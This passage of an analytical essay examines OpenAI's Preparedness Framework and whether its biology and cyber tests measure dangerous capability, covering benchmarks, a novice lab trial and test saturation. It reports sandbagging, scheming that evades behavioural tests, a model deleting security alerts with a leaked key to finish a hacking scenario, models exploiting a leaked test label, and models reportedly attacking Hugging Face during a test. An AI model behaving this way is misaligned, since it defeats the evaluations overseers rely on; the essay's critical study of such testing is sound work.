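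Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, but he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, according to Fortune (2025).

By 2026 some evaluators doubted that tests should follow the release schedule. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that releasing a model was "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes him a week after news broke that OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. If Hobbhahn is right, tests that OpenAI is required to run only before deployment can come too late, even if they are all accurate.

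Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, wrote the forum review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He agrees with the newspaper's sources that OpenAI has rushed tests to finish them before a release. He would prefer a safety buffer to more testing time, because he thinks delays have significant drawbacks and are usually unnecessary. The buffer would be a cautious estimate of how much higher the model would score with better testing.

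Suppose the indicative threshold on a test is 65%, and staff estimate that better prompts and tools could add up to 15 points in the months after release. With a 15-point buffer, they would treat any score of 50% or more as reaching the threshold. They could also leave some of the testing until after the release, because a model that scored 40% would probably stay below the threshold even as users learned to get more out of it. OpenAI writes that it takes this kind of uncertainty into account, but it doesn't give a margin. A 15-point buffer would produce more false alarms, and OpenAI would have to respond to them with deep dives or unnecessary safeguards.

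Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls automated evaluation inevitable given the scale of the task. Near a threshold, however, he thinks it "super unwise" to rely on nothing else, and he wants OpenAI to be very generous with deep dives. One of his reasons is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A low score looks the same whether the model is weak or hiding its strength. OpenAI lists sandbagging among its Research Categories, so it doesn't have to check for it at each release, although the conclusions it draws from every low score depend on whether the model was sandbagging.

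### Who sets the line, and for which dangers

OpenAI also writes the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the scores. Stein-Perlman notes that the High threshold for biology doesn't specify how many novices a model has to help. It could mean 0.01% of them or all of them, and a test designed for one reading would be useless for the other.

Mowshowitz questions the 2024 baseline for AI self-improvement, which leaves out whatever help researchers were already getting from AI that year. He thinks OpenAI would already have been very close to the High threshold in 2025 if it had used a 2021 baseline, as it did for biology. Stein-Perlman is less worried about this threshold and doesn't find models below it frightening.

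Outside testing could limit OpenAI's discretion, but OpenAI decides when to ask for it. Stein-Perlman calls this arrangement weaker but more honest than the first version of the framework, because he says OpenAI promised independent audits in that version and then ignored the promise. Mowshowitz expects that OpenAI could also give outsiders very little time, let them find something worrying and proceed anyway. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give testers access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". In July 2026, some testers were still getting days instead of weeks for their work.

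Mowshowitz's broadest objection is that OpenAI prepares only for dangers it can name and measure. The first version of the framework had a category for unknown unknowns, dangers nobody had yet identified, but version 2 doesn't. OpenAI can add a danger to the framework once somebody discovers it, but he thinks the category was meant to prepare for dangers before then. He accepts that listing dangers one by one can work for models that do only what humans can anticipate, but he doesn't expect it to work for models smarter than the people making the list.

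OpenAI also dropped persuasion, which it now handles through its usage policies. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that this was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". An AI safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. That difficulty is a practical reason to leave persuasion out of a release test, but it has no bearing on how dangerous persuasion is. Mowshowitz wanted persuasion restored, at least as a Research Category.

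The critics disagree about both changes. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI was right to remove persuasion, and he welcomed the end of the unknown unknowns category because it had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. To prepare for unknown dangers, OpenAI would need something other than tests for specific ones, such as a general limit on capability or a rule for pausing when a model did something unexpected.

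Stein-Perlman praised the wide scope of testing, which includes some agents that only OpenAI's staff use. He also liked the rule that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. Mowshowitz preferred the new biology thresholds to the old ones and was glad that OpenAI planned to start building safeguards before it needed them. He also credited the company with being clear that the document doesn't bind it.

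### Results without an explanation

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) argues that companies publish test scores that often look high, then conclude that the model is safe without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. But o3 did well on one of the four biology tests that Stein-Perlman examined, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. He thought these results suggested that o3 did have the dangerous capability, and certainly didn't rule it out.

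OpenAI also hasn't said what score on the hacking tests would indicate danger. Stein-Perlman points out that Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, scored 70% on the professional-level challenges without using the internet.

He makes similar complaints about other companies. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, but published only six multiple-choice results, with no human scores for comparison. On one set of hacking tests, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did generally better than an earlier model. So the weakness isn't unique to OpenAI's framework, and a different framework might not fix it.

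A commenter on the post defended the companies' high thresholds. The commenter, who considered current tests "basically worthless as capability markers", argued that they don't require a model to remember things over long periods or learn continuously, so a high score overstates how useful the model would be in real work. This is a fair reply to the claim that o3's scores suggested danger, but an awkward defence of automated testing, because it means the tests leave out abilities that matter.

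Two academic studies from 2025 found related gaps in what companies report. *Audit Cards* concludes that most evaluation reports omit the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares companies' reports of chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM, and recommends more transparency where reporting is still limited. These omissions make it difficult for readers to judge the quality of the tests, but they don't show that the tests were bad.

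OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025, the day before it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It didn't publish a system card for the model, explaining that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI released the more capable o3 the same week, with a system card. The missing card also doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the tests. But OpenAI's promise to publish its findings covers only frontier models, and OpenAI decides which models count. If it misjudges one, outsiders don't get the results that would reveal the mistake.

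### Why the motive matters less than the evidence

OpenAI's tests aren't necessarily bad even if the critics are right that it automated them to release faster. A hospital might adopt a rapid blood test to shorten its queues, and the test could still be as accurate as the slow one. Slow methods can also be invalid. If a test covers the wrong step in making a pathogen, running it for six months won't reveal whether the model can help with the step that matters.

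A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, offers a better way to judge a test. The method is to compare a company's specific claim with what the company tested, regardless of its motive or how long the testing took. Even a rigorous test can fail to justify the conclusion somebody draws from it. The brief's example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning.

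Staff who build and run an automated suite have to choose the proxies, the cut-offs, the number of attempts and when to stop looking for better prompts. A deadline could push each choice slightly towards a lower score without making any of them look unreasonable. If five such choices each took 3 points off, a model that should have scored 68% would score 53%, well below a threshold of 65%. Readers could judge the choices on their merits if they could see them all, but OpenAI doesn't publish some of the details, including its indicative thresholds. Readers therefore have to guess, and it is reasonable for them to consider what the company wanted to find.

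To defend its method, OpenAI would have to show that its automated scores agree with slower studies, for both the models the suite cleared and those it flagged. It would also have to show that staff have time to investigate a surprising result before launch. Heidecke's assurance that the company has found a good balance is not evidence of either.

The critics would have to find a dangerous capability that longer testing reveals and the automated suite misses. The newspaper's closest example is GPT-4. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with the testing said that evaluators discovered dangerous capabilities two months in. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for only a few days, it might have released the model before anyone found them. But this account doesn't identify the capabilities, and OpenAI hadn't yet built the automated suite, which might have found them on the first day.

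It seems fair to put most of the burden of proof on OpenAI. The company claims that a release is safe, and it can produce evidence for its case much more easily than critics can for theirs, because it has the models, the tests and the unpublished results.

### The difficulty of proving that a capability is absent

A third position rejects the assumption, shared by OpenAI and some of its critics, that good enough tests could show a model to be safe. METR took a moderate version of this view after testing o3 for OpenAI, writing that testing capabilities before deployment is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports. The stronger version is that no test of this kind can establish that a capability is absent. Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may be incapable,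 or it may have had the wrong prompt, too few attempts or a reason to hold back.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test's result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack each time it tries. If testers run it 16 times, as OpenAI did with its hacking challenges, there is a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) that they never see a success. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Automation helps because extra attempts take little effort, but the testers can't try a method of attack that they haven't thought of.

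One alternative is for a company to apply safeguards whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability, instead of waiting for tests to show that the model has it. OpenAI partly follows this approach. It promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and it has since treated some models as High without proof that they were. But precaution has drawbacks, such as refusing to help biologists with legitimate questions. A company also still needs tests to decide when precaution should begin, unless it applies the strictest safeguards to every model.

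Another alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, like those engineers write for nuclear plants and railways. A low test score would be one premise, alongside evidence about who can use the model, how the company monitors them and what happens if a safeguard fails. OpenAI's Safeguards Report includes some of this evidence. But the company prepares these reports for models that reach a threshold, so whether anybody has to make the fuller argument depends largely on the capability tests.

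Safety cases partly share this problem, because some of their premises also depend on tests. Stein-Perlman argues that observing a model's behavior can't provide strong evidence that it isn't scheming (hiding its real aims until it has a chance to act on them). Such a model might misbehave too rarely to do so during testing. A safety case is still more robust than a single score, provided its other premises would hold if the score were wrong.

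### Four points of disagreement

Much of the dispute comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Do the tests measure the dangerous capability? OpenAI treats its automated scores as useful signs that a model may have crossed a threshold. Stein-Perlman finds that the published scores often don't support the conclusions that companies draw from them.
- How much capability do the tests miss? OpenAI accepts that its scores are only a lower bound. Stein-Perlman thinks companies' scores fall well short of what their models can really do, and he wants an explicit buffer.
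- What does a short testing period cost? OpenAI attributes the time it saves to automation. Testers who spoke to the Financial Times thought the work had become less thorough.
- Do the results change decisions? OpenAI's framework ties safeguards to what the SAG and company leadership conclude from the evidence. Stein-Perlman doubts that test results have much practical effect on what companies train, release or protect, and Mowshowitz expects leadership to do what it wants.

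## Whether biology tests show that a model could help make a weapon

Biology is the easiest area in which to check whether OpenAI's tests measure the dangerous capability, because researchers can compare models' written answers with what people achieve in a real laboratory. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and getting from a test score to that conclusion takes several steps:

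| Step | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| The model answers expert questions about biology | Automated tests |
| The model works out why a laboratory procedure failed | Automated tests, in writing |
| People using the model complete the laboratory work | Trials with harmless materials |
| Novices do better with the model than without it | Trials with a control group |
| More people succeed in causing severe harm | Forecasts and expert judgement |

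Any step can fail even if the one before it holds. For example, a model might correctly explain why cells in a dish are dying when an expert describes the symptoms, but a novice looking at the same dish might not notice anything wrong.

OpenAI's automated tests cover the first two steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company chose them on the hypothesis that one of the main obstacles for a would-be attacker is learning wet-lab skills (hands-on work with cells and liquids), especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. If that is correct, the tests cover the right subject. But they measure whether the model has the knowledge, and the threshold depends on whether a novice can use it.

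### OpenAI's four tests for High

The Astra system card gives an indicative threshold for each test, which OpenAI had not done for o3. The last column counts all of Astra's refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 on published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
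| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 on unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI bases all the thresholds on human experts' scores. For three of the tests, it uses its estimate of the experts' 80th-percentile score. For the tacit knowledge test, it uses the experts' consensus score of 80%.

OpenAI adjusts for refusals because it trains its models to decline some dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. The adjustment determines the result on the tacit knowledge test, where it adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers out of 60. Counting all 16 as correct is generous, but Astra still scores above 80% under a stricter method that leaves them out, with 38 of the remaining 44 right (86%).

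Astra therefore exceeded three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI decided to treat it as High. The company also considered red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory studies, and said that further laboratory studies of novices might change its conclusion.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, published the best known of the four tests in April 2025. Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a detailed laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and offers four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

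SecureBio also gave the test to 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Luca Righetti of METR writes in *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that o3 did better than 94% of the experts in their own specialties.

The strict marking makes the gap look larger than it would on an ordinary test. Suppose that every question has six statements and that errors on them are independent. Experts who judged 78% of statements correctly would then get about 22% of whole questions right (0.78⁶), and o3 would get about 43% right by judging 87% of statements correctly. That is still an impressive lead over specialists, but scoring twice as high doesn't mean that o3 knew twice as much virology.

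GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that. According to the Astra system card, Astra scored 57.8% in SecureBio's own testing, the highest score SecureBio had seen. But Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on SecureBio's questions about dangerous human pathogens, and it did worse on a test of very rare expert knowledge.

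In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other public tests companies commonly use. It tests practical knowledge that is hard to look up, whereas one of the others resembles a science quiz. They are less impressed by the original ProtocolQA, because a real attacker could look up the correct version of each flawed protocol in the test.

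Even a very good written test does not by itself show that a model could help make a biological weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that scored near the top on the Virology Capabilities Test, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the next two steps in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally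 block dangerous requests.

The participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

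Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of those without (6.6%). The difference in this main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was not significant.

The detailed results gave more reason to think the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them.

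Models were least useful for assembling DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. People with and without models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

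Models help novices much more with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this appears to be an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4. The only exception was a set of long-form virology questions, on which the two groups did about equally well.

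Together, the two trials suggest that much of the advantage a model provides on computer-based tasks disappears in lab work. But the trials differ in their tasks and participants, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much is lost.

### What nine successes can and cannot rule out

The laboratory trial doesn't rule out that models help novices. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, four with models and five without, so the comparison is very sensitive to luck. If two more people with models had succeeded and two fewer without them, the success rates would have been 7.8% and 3.9%, and the result would have suggested that AI doubles a novice's chance of success.

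The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of success to about a quarter, having no effect, or more than doubling them.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the sequence with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were also far too high. Given how few people succeeded, the researchers calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

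The trial's null result is only weak evidence against the possibility that models double the odds. If models had no effect, a trial like this would find nothing significant about 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If they doubled the odds, it would still find nothing significant 64% of the time. The null result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if models have no effect as if they double the odds. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that models have no effect at about 60%. The trial is better evidence against a tripling, which would have produced a null result only 27% of the time.

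The researchers built a statistical model that combined all five tasks. It estimates that AI assistance makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The researchers designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a test specified in advance, but it uses much more of the evidence than the nine successes alone.

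A 1.4-fold gain on each task could compound into a large one over a whole project. If three tasks each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, independently of each other, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high. However, the researchers' model puts the gain for the core sequence at only 1.32-fold, so the trial shows little sign of this compounding.

OpenAI hasn't said how much help counts as "meaningful" in numerical terms, so nobody can say whether 1.4 is enough for High. Anthropic did set a number for one written planning exercise with Claude Opus 4, a fivefold improvement. But Ho and Berg point out that people using only the internet scored 25% on it, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%.

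There is even less evidence for the last step, from uplift to severe harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Given the trial's results, mid-2025 models are unlikely to provide that much uplift. The forecast is also an informed guess that nobody can check, because human-caused outbreaks aren't observed often enough.

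The trial also differs from the situation that OpenAI's threshold describes. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which made the task easier for the participants than it would be for an attacker. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks and would probably be more motivated. OpenAI's novice also has a basic technical background, whereas only half of the participants came from biological fields. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

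The results also depend on the age of the models. Most participants used models such as o3 for most of the trial, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

### Construct validity

Researchers who design tests would describe the gap between the Virology Capabilities Test and the laboratory trial as a question of construct validity. A construct is something that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence, depression or the ability to help a novice make a pathogen. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about the construct. A well-marked virology exam accurately measures performance on virology exams, but it may not show whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen.

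The most useful evidence would show whether models with higher test scores help novices more in the laboratory. The trial can't show this. Participants switched between models as they liked, so the laboratory result can't be matched to even one test score, and researchers would need trials of several models with a range of scores. Until then, OpenAI can't say how much a model that scores 31% or 58% would help a novice in the laboratory.

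Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, so the tests don't measure how well a model helps a confused person who leaves out the crucial fact. The other is that the models could have helped more if people had known how to use them. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture for analysis, which seems a missed opportunity in work that depends on how cells look. Yet people who used models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

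If the tests leave out an obstacle that models can't help with, high scores will continue to overstate the danger. But if people simply needed more practice, real uplift could rise even if the models don't improve.

Comparing tests with each other also provides evidence about construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several tests of the same ability should broadly agree. OpenAI's tests don't entirely agree. ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses glaring errors in well-known published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses subtler errors in unpublished ones. One would expect a model to do better relative to experts on ProtocolQA, but Astra was below the expert threshold on that test and well above it on TroubleshootingBench.

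The choice of experts could explain this discrepancy. OpenAI compared models with 19 scientists on ProtocolQA and 12 on TroubleshootingBench. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile depends on two or three people's scores, so a slightly different group could have produced a noticeably different threshold.

But similar discrepancies appear when models are compared only with each other. The creator of BioLP-bench, another troubleshooting test, reports in a comment on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* that GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored similarly on ProtocolQA (53% and 48%) but not on BioLP-bench (17% and 7.1%). If both tests measured a general ability to troubleshoot laboratory work, GPT-4o should not have scored more than twice as high as Claude on only one of them.

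Problems like these are common in AI testing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 language model benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and about 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

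The review covers academic conference papers up to 2024, so it doesn't directly assess OpenAI's tests. By its standards, the four tests are better than average in one respect, because they all include a comparison with human experts, which only 32.4% of the reviewed papers did. They are weaker on realism because they use written questions, while the threshold concerns physical work.

### How saturation removes a test's power to reassure

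Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". A model that can't answer written questions about troubleshooting probably can't coach a beginner through a real failure. But even with help from a model that can answer them, a beginner may still fail for many other reasons.

Righetti set out the logic more precisely after OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024. OpenAI had concluded that the model could not meaningfully help a novice, and supported this with three multiple-choice tests. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, he argued that such tests can support that conclusion only if they are clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails them. He found that none of the three met both conditions:

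- On ProtocolQA, which was probably easy enough, o1-preview scored 81%. Human experts with access to Google had scored about 79%, so the model hadn't failed.
- On the tacit knowledge test, a nearly finished version scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison.
- On a test about planning DNA experiments, the model scored 39%, well below the experts' 60%. But this test was so hard, and so different from hands-on work, that a model could fail it and still be useful to a novice.

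He concluded that he couldn't tell from the tests whether o1-preview was dangerous, and he wasn't sure that OpenAI could either.

Saturation makes the second condition impossible to meet. As models improve, they all begin to exceed a test's threshold, including those that would be of little use to an attacker. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. If 95% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones exceed the threshold, a score below it reduces that chance to under 3%. If harmless models improve until 95% of them exceed it too, the chance stays at 30% whatever the result.

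A saturated test flags almost every model, whether or not it is dangerous. Its recall, the share of dangerous models it flags, therefore stays very high. A company that tracked only recall would not notice that the test no longer distinguished dangerous models from the rest.

People in the field call a test "saturated" either when models have beaten the experts or when models have little room left to improve. Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated in 2025 because its model had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. A test with that much room left can still show which of two models knows more. But if the expert score is the indicative threshold, the test can no longer clear any model that exceeds it.

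OpenAI says that two of its four tests for High, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated and that it is considering retiring them. If it retired both without replacing them, Astra would go from exceeding three of four thresholds to exceeding one of two, with no change in the model.

Replacing an easy test with a harder one doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a model that fails a very hard test may still be dangerous, as Righetti pointed out about the DNA test. Failing a test rules out danger only if the test is a little easier than helping a novice make a weapon, and nobody knows how hard that is without laboratory trials.

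### Whether it is safe to overstate the danger

OpenAI has a reasonable answer to much of this criticism. If written tests overstate the danger of its models, the company will apply safeguards too early, which is better than too late. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that OpenAI is putting protections in place while laboratory studies of novices continue. It did this in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High without proof that the model had reached the threshold.

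Ho and Berg accepted similar reasoning from Anthropic. They found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its protections because nobody could rule out the possibility.

This defence works when OpenAI turns on safeguards in response to a high score, the safeguards are effective, and the burden on legitimate biologists is tolerable. It is much weaker for a company that publishes a model's weights, because users can then train the model further to remove its refusals.

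Written tests may sometimes understate the danger, contrary to the assumption that they overstate it. Righetti describes an OpenAI test of long biology questions on which novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. GPT-4o by itself apparently scored close to zero. He cautions that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between testing the novices and testing the model alone. If the results are comparable, a test of the model alone would have missed almost all of the help it gave people, who could break a problem into parts and check the answers.

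A study that is too small could also lead a company to remove safeguards it still needs. OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies may show Astra doesn't belong at High, which is sensible if the studies are large enough to detect an effect. Another trial with nine successes would probably miss even a doubling of the odds. OpenAI could guard against this by deciding in advance how much uplift a study must be able to rule out.

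The defence fails completely at the Critical threshold, which covers helping an expert to develop a new threat. OpenAI used its tests for Critical to clear Astra, so a test that misses something there leads to too little protection. OpenAI ran four automated tests of whether Astra could predict the results of biological experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. The best result on each, including those from a version trained not to refuse, was below the indicative threshold:

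| Test for Critical | Best Astra result | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a harmless virus used to carry genes | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical. By Righetti's standard, the tests support this conclusion only if they are clearly easier than helping an expert design a new threat. OpenAI makes that argument for the protein test, which is more constrained than an open-ended design problem. It also calls the thresholds preliminary and says three were difficult to set. For those three, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

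One of the tests that OpenAI is retiring shows how easily such results can be wrong. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and it wasn't supposed to know that exactly one always did. Some unfinished versions of Astra worked this out from a label that OpenAI had accidentally left in the test environment. A model that knew this could score 20% by guessing, against a threshold of 30%. The finished model scored 0%, so the leak didn't inflate its result, but OpenAI discovered it only by reading transcripts of the model's work.

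The new tests also omit one of the two obstacles that OpenAI says stand between a model and Critical. All four concern the design of new pathogens, and none covers creative ideation. The available evidence on ideation comes from human evaluators. When SecureBio examined GPT-5.5, three experienced biologists spent about 22 hours talking with two versions of the model. Given a set of samples and a research aim, one version proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real study not yet published. SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

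## Whether cyber and AI research tests show real capability

In biology, OpenAI has to infer what people could do in a laboratory from what a model writes. Hacking tests can come much closer to the real task, because a model attacks a practice computer with the same commands it would use on a real target. The main difference is that practice networks are usually smaller, tidier and less well defended than the systems a serious attacker would target.

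### Three automated tests for High

OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws that are useful in practice, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) links these skills to three automated tests.

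| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Break into a vulnerable program, or solve a code-breaking puzzle, to recover a hidden string | Share of professional-level challenges solved within 12 attempts | Planning and running a whole campaign on messy real systems |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit a real, known flaw in a web application without a description of the flaw or the source code | Average success on a single attempt, over three runs | All other software, including operating systems |
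| Cyber Range | Chain several attacks together across a simulated network | Share of scenarios completed at least once in 16 attempts | Defenders who might notice the attack, and the clutter of a network that people use |

OpenAI acknowledges all these gaps and therefore considers excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. It kept that wording in the February 2026 system card for its next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

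OpenAI is sensibly cautious in saying that high scores on these tests are not sufficient to show High capability. Calling them necessary is a stronger claim, because it means that one low score can rule out High capability. OpenAI's definition of High offers two routes: automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model that was excellent at finding and exploiting flaws but could not navigate large networks would meet the second description and still fail the Cyber Range. OpenAI could reply that past incidents required all three skills, but the people behind those incidents had to supply every skill themselves. An experienced criminal group could get the flaws from a model and do the rest itself.

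### How GPT-5.3-Codex crossed the line

In December 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High because the model wasn't consistent enough. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to exceed the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, so it treated the model as High.

The two models did equally well at capture the flag. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI's test of consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts, so the gap is about three attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, two equally good models would differ by that much or more about half the time.

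The Cyber Range gives better evidence of a real difference. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass 81% of the time. The test is therefore a poor measure of whether an attacker could depend on a model, though it is a good way to find out whether the model can ever complete an attack.

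Range scores also change when OpenAI changes the scenarios. In December, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9 of 11 scenarios, or 82%, slightly more than the 80% GPT-5.3-Codex scored in February, but OpenAI did not treat it as High. By February, OpenAI had added four scenarios, none of which the older model could complete, and its score fell to 60%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would therefore have exceeded a 75% threshold in December but not in February.

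Some successes are hard to classify. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alerts that the system locked it out. The model then found a key that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, deleted the alerts and retrieved the flag. OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the model failed from then on. Real networks contain such mistakes too, and a real attacker would have used the key, so the success may be as good a measure of the model's ability as the later failures.

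Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, found less improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex had an average success rate of 86% on Irregular's simulated network attacks and 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, while the general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 100% and 80%. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as a "conservative deployment posture" and finds the model most useful for narrow, clearly defined tasks.

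### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built a longer test called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to steal data from a protected database. This requires exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and taking programs apart to see how they work. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

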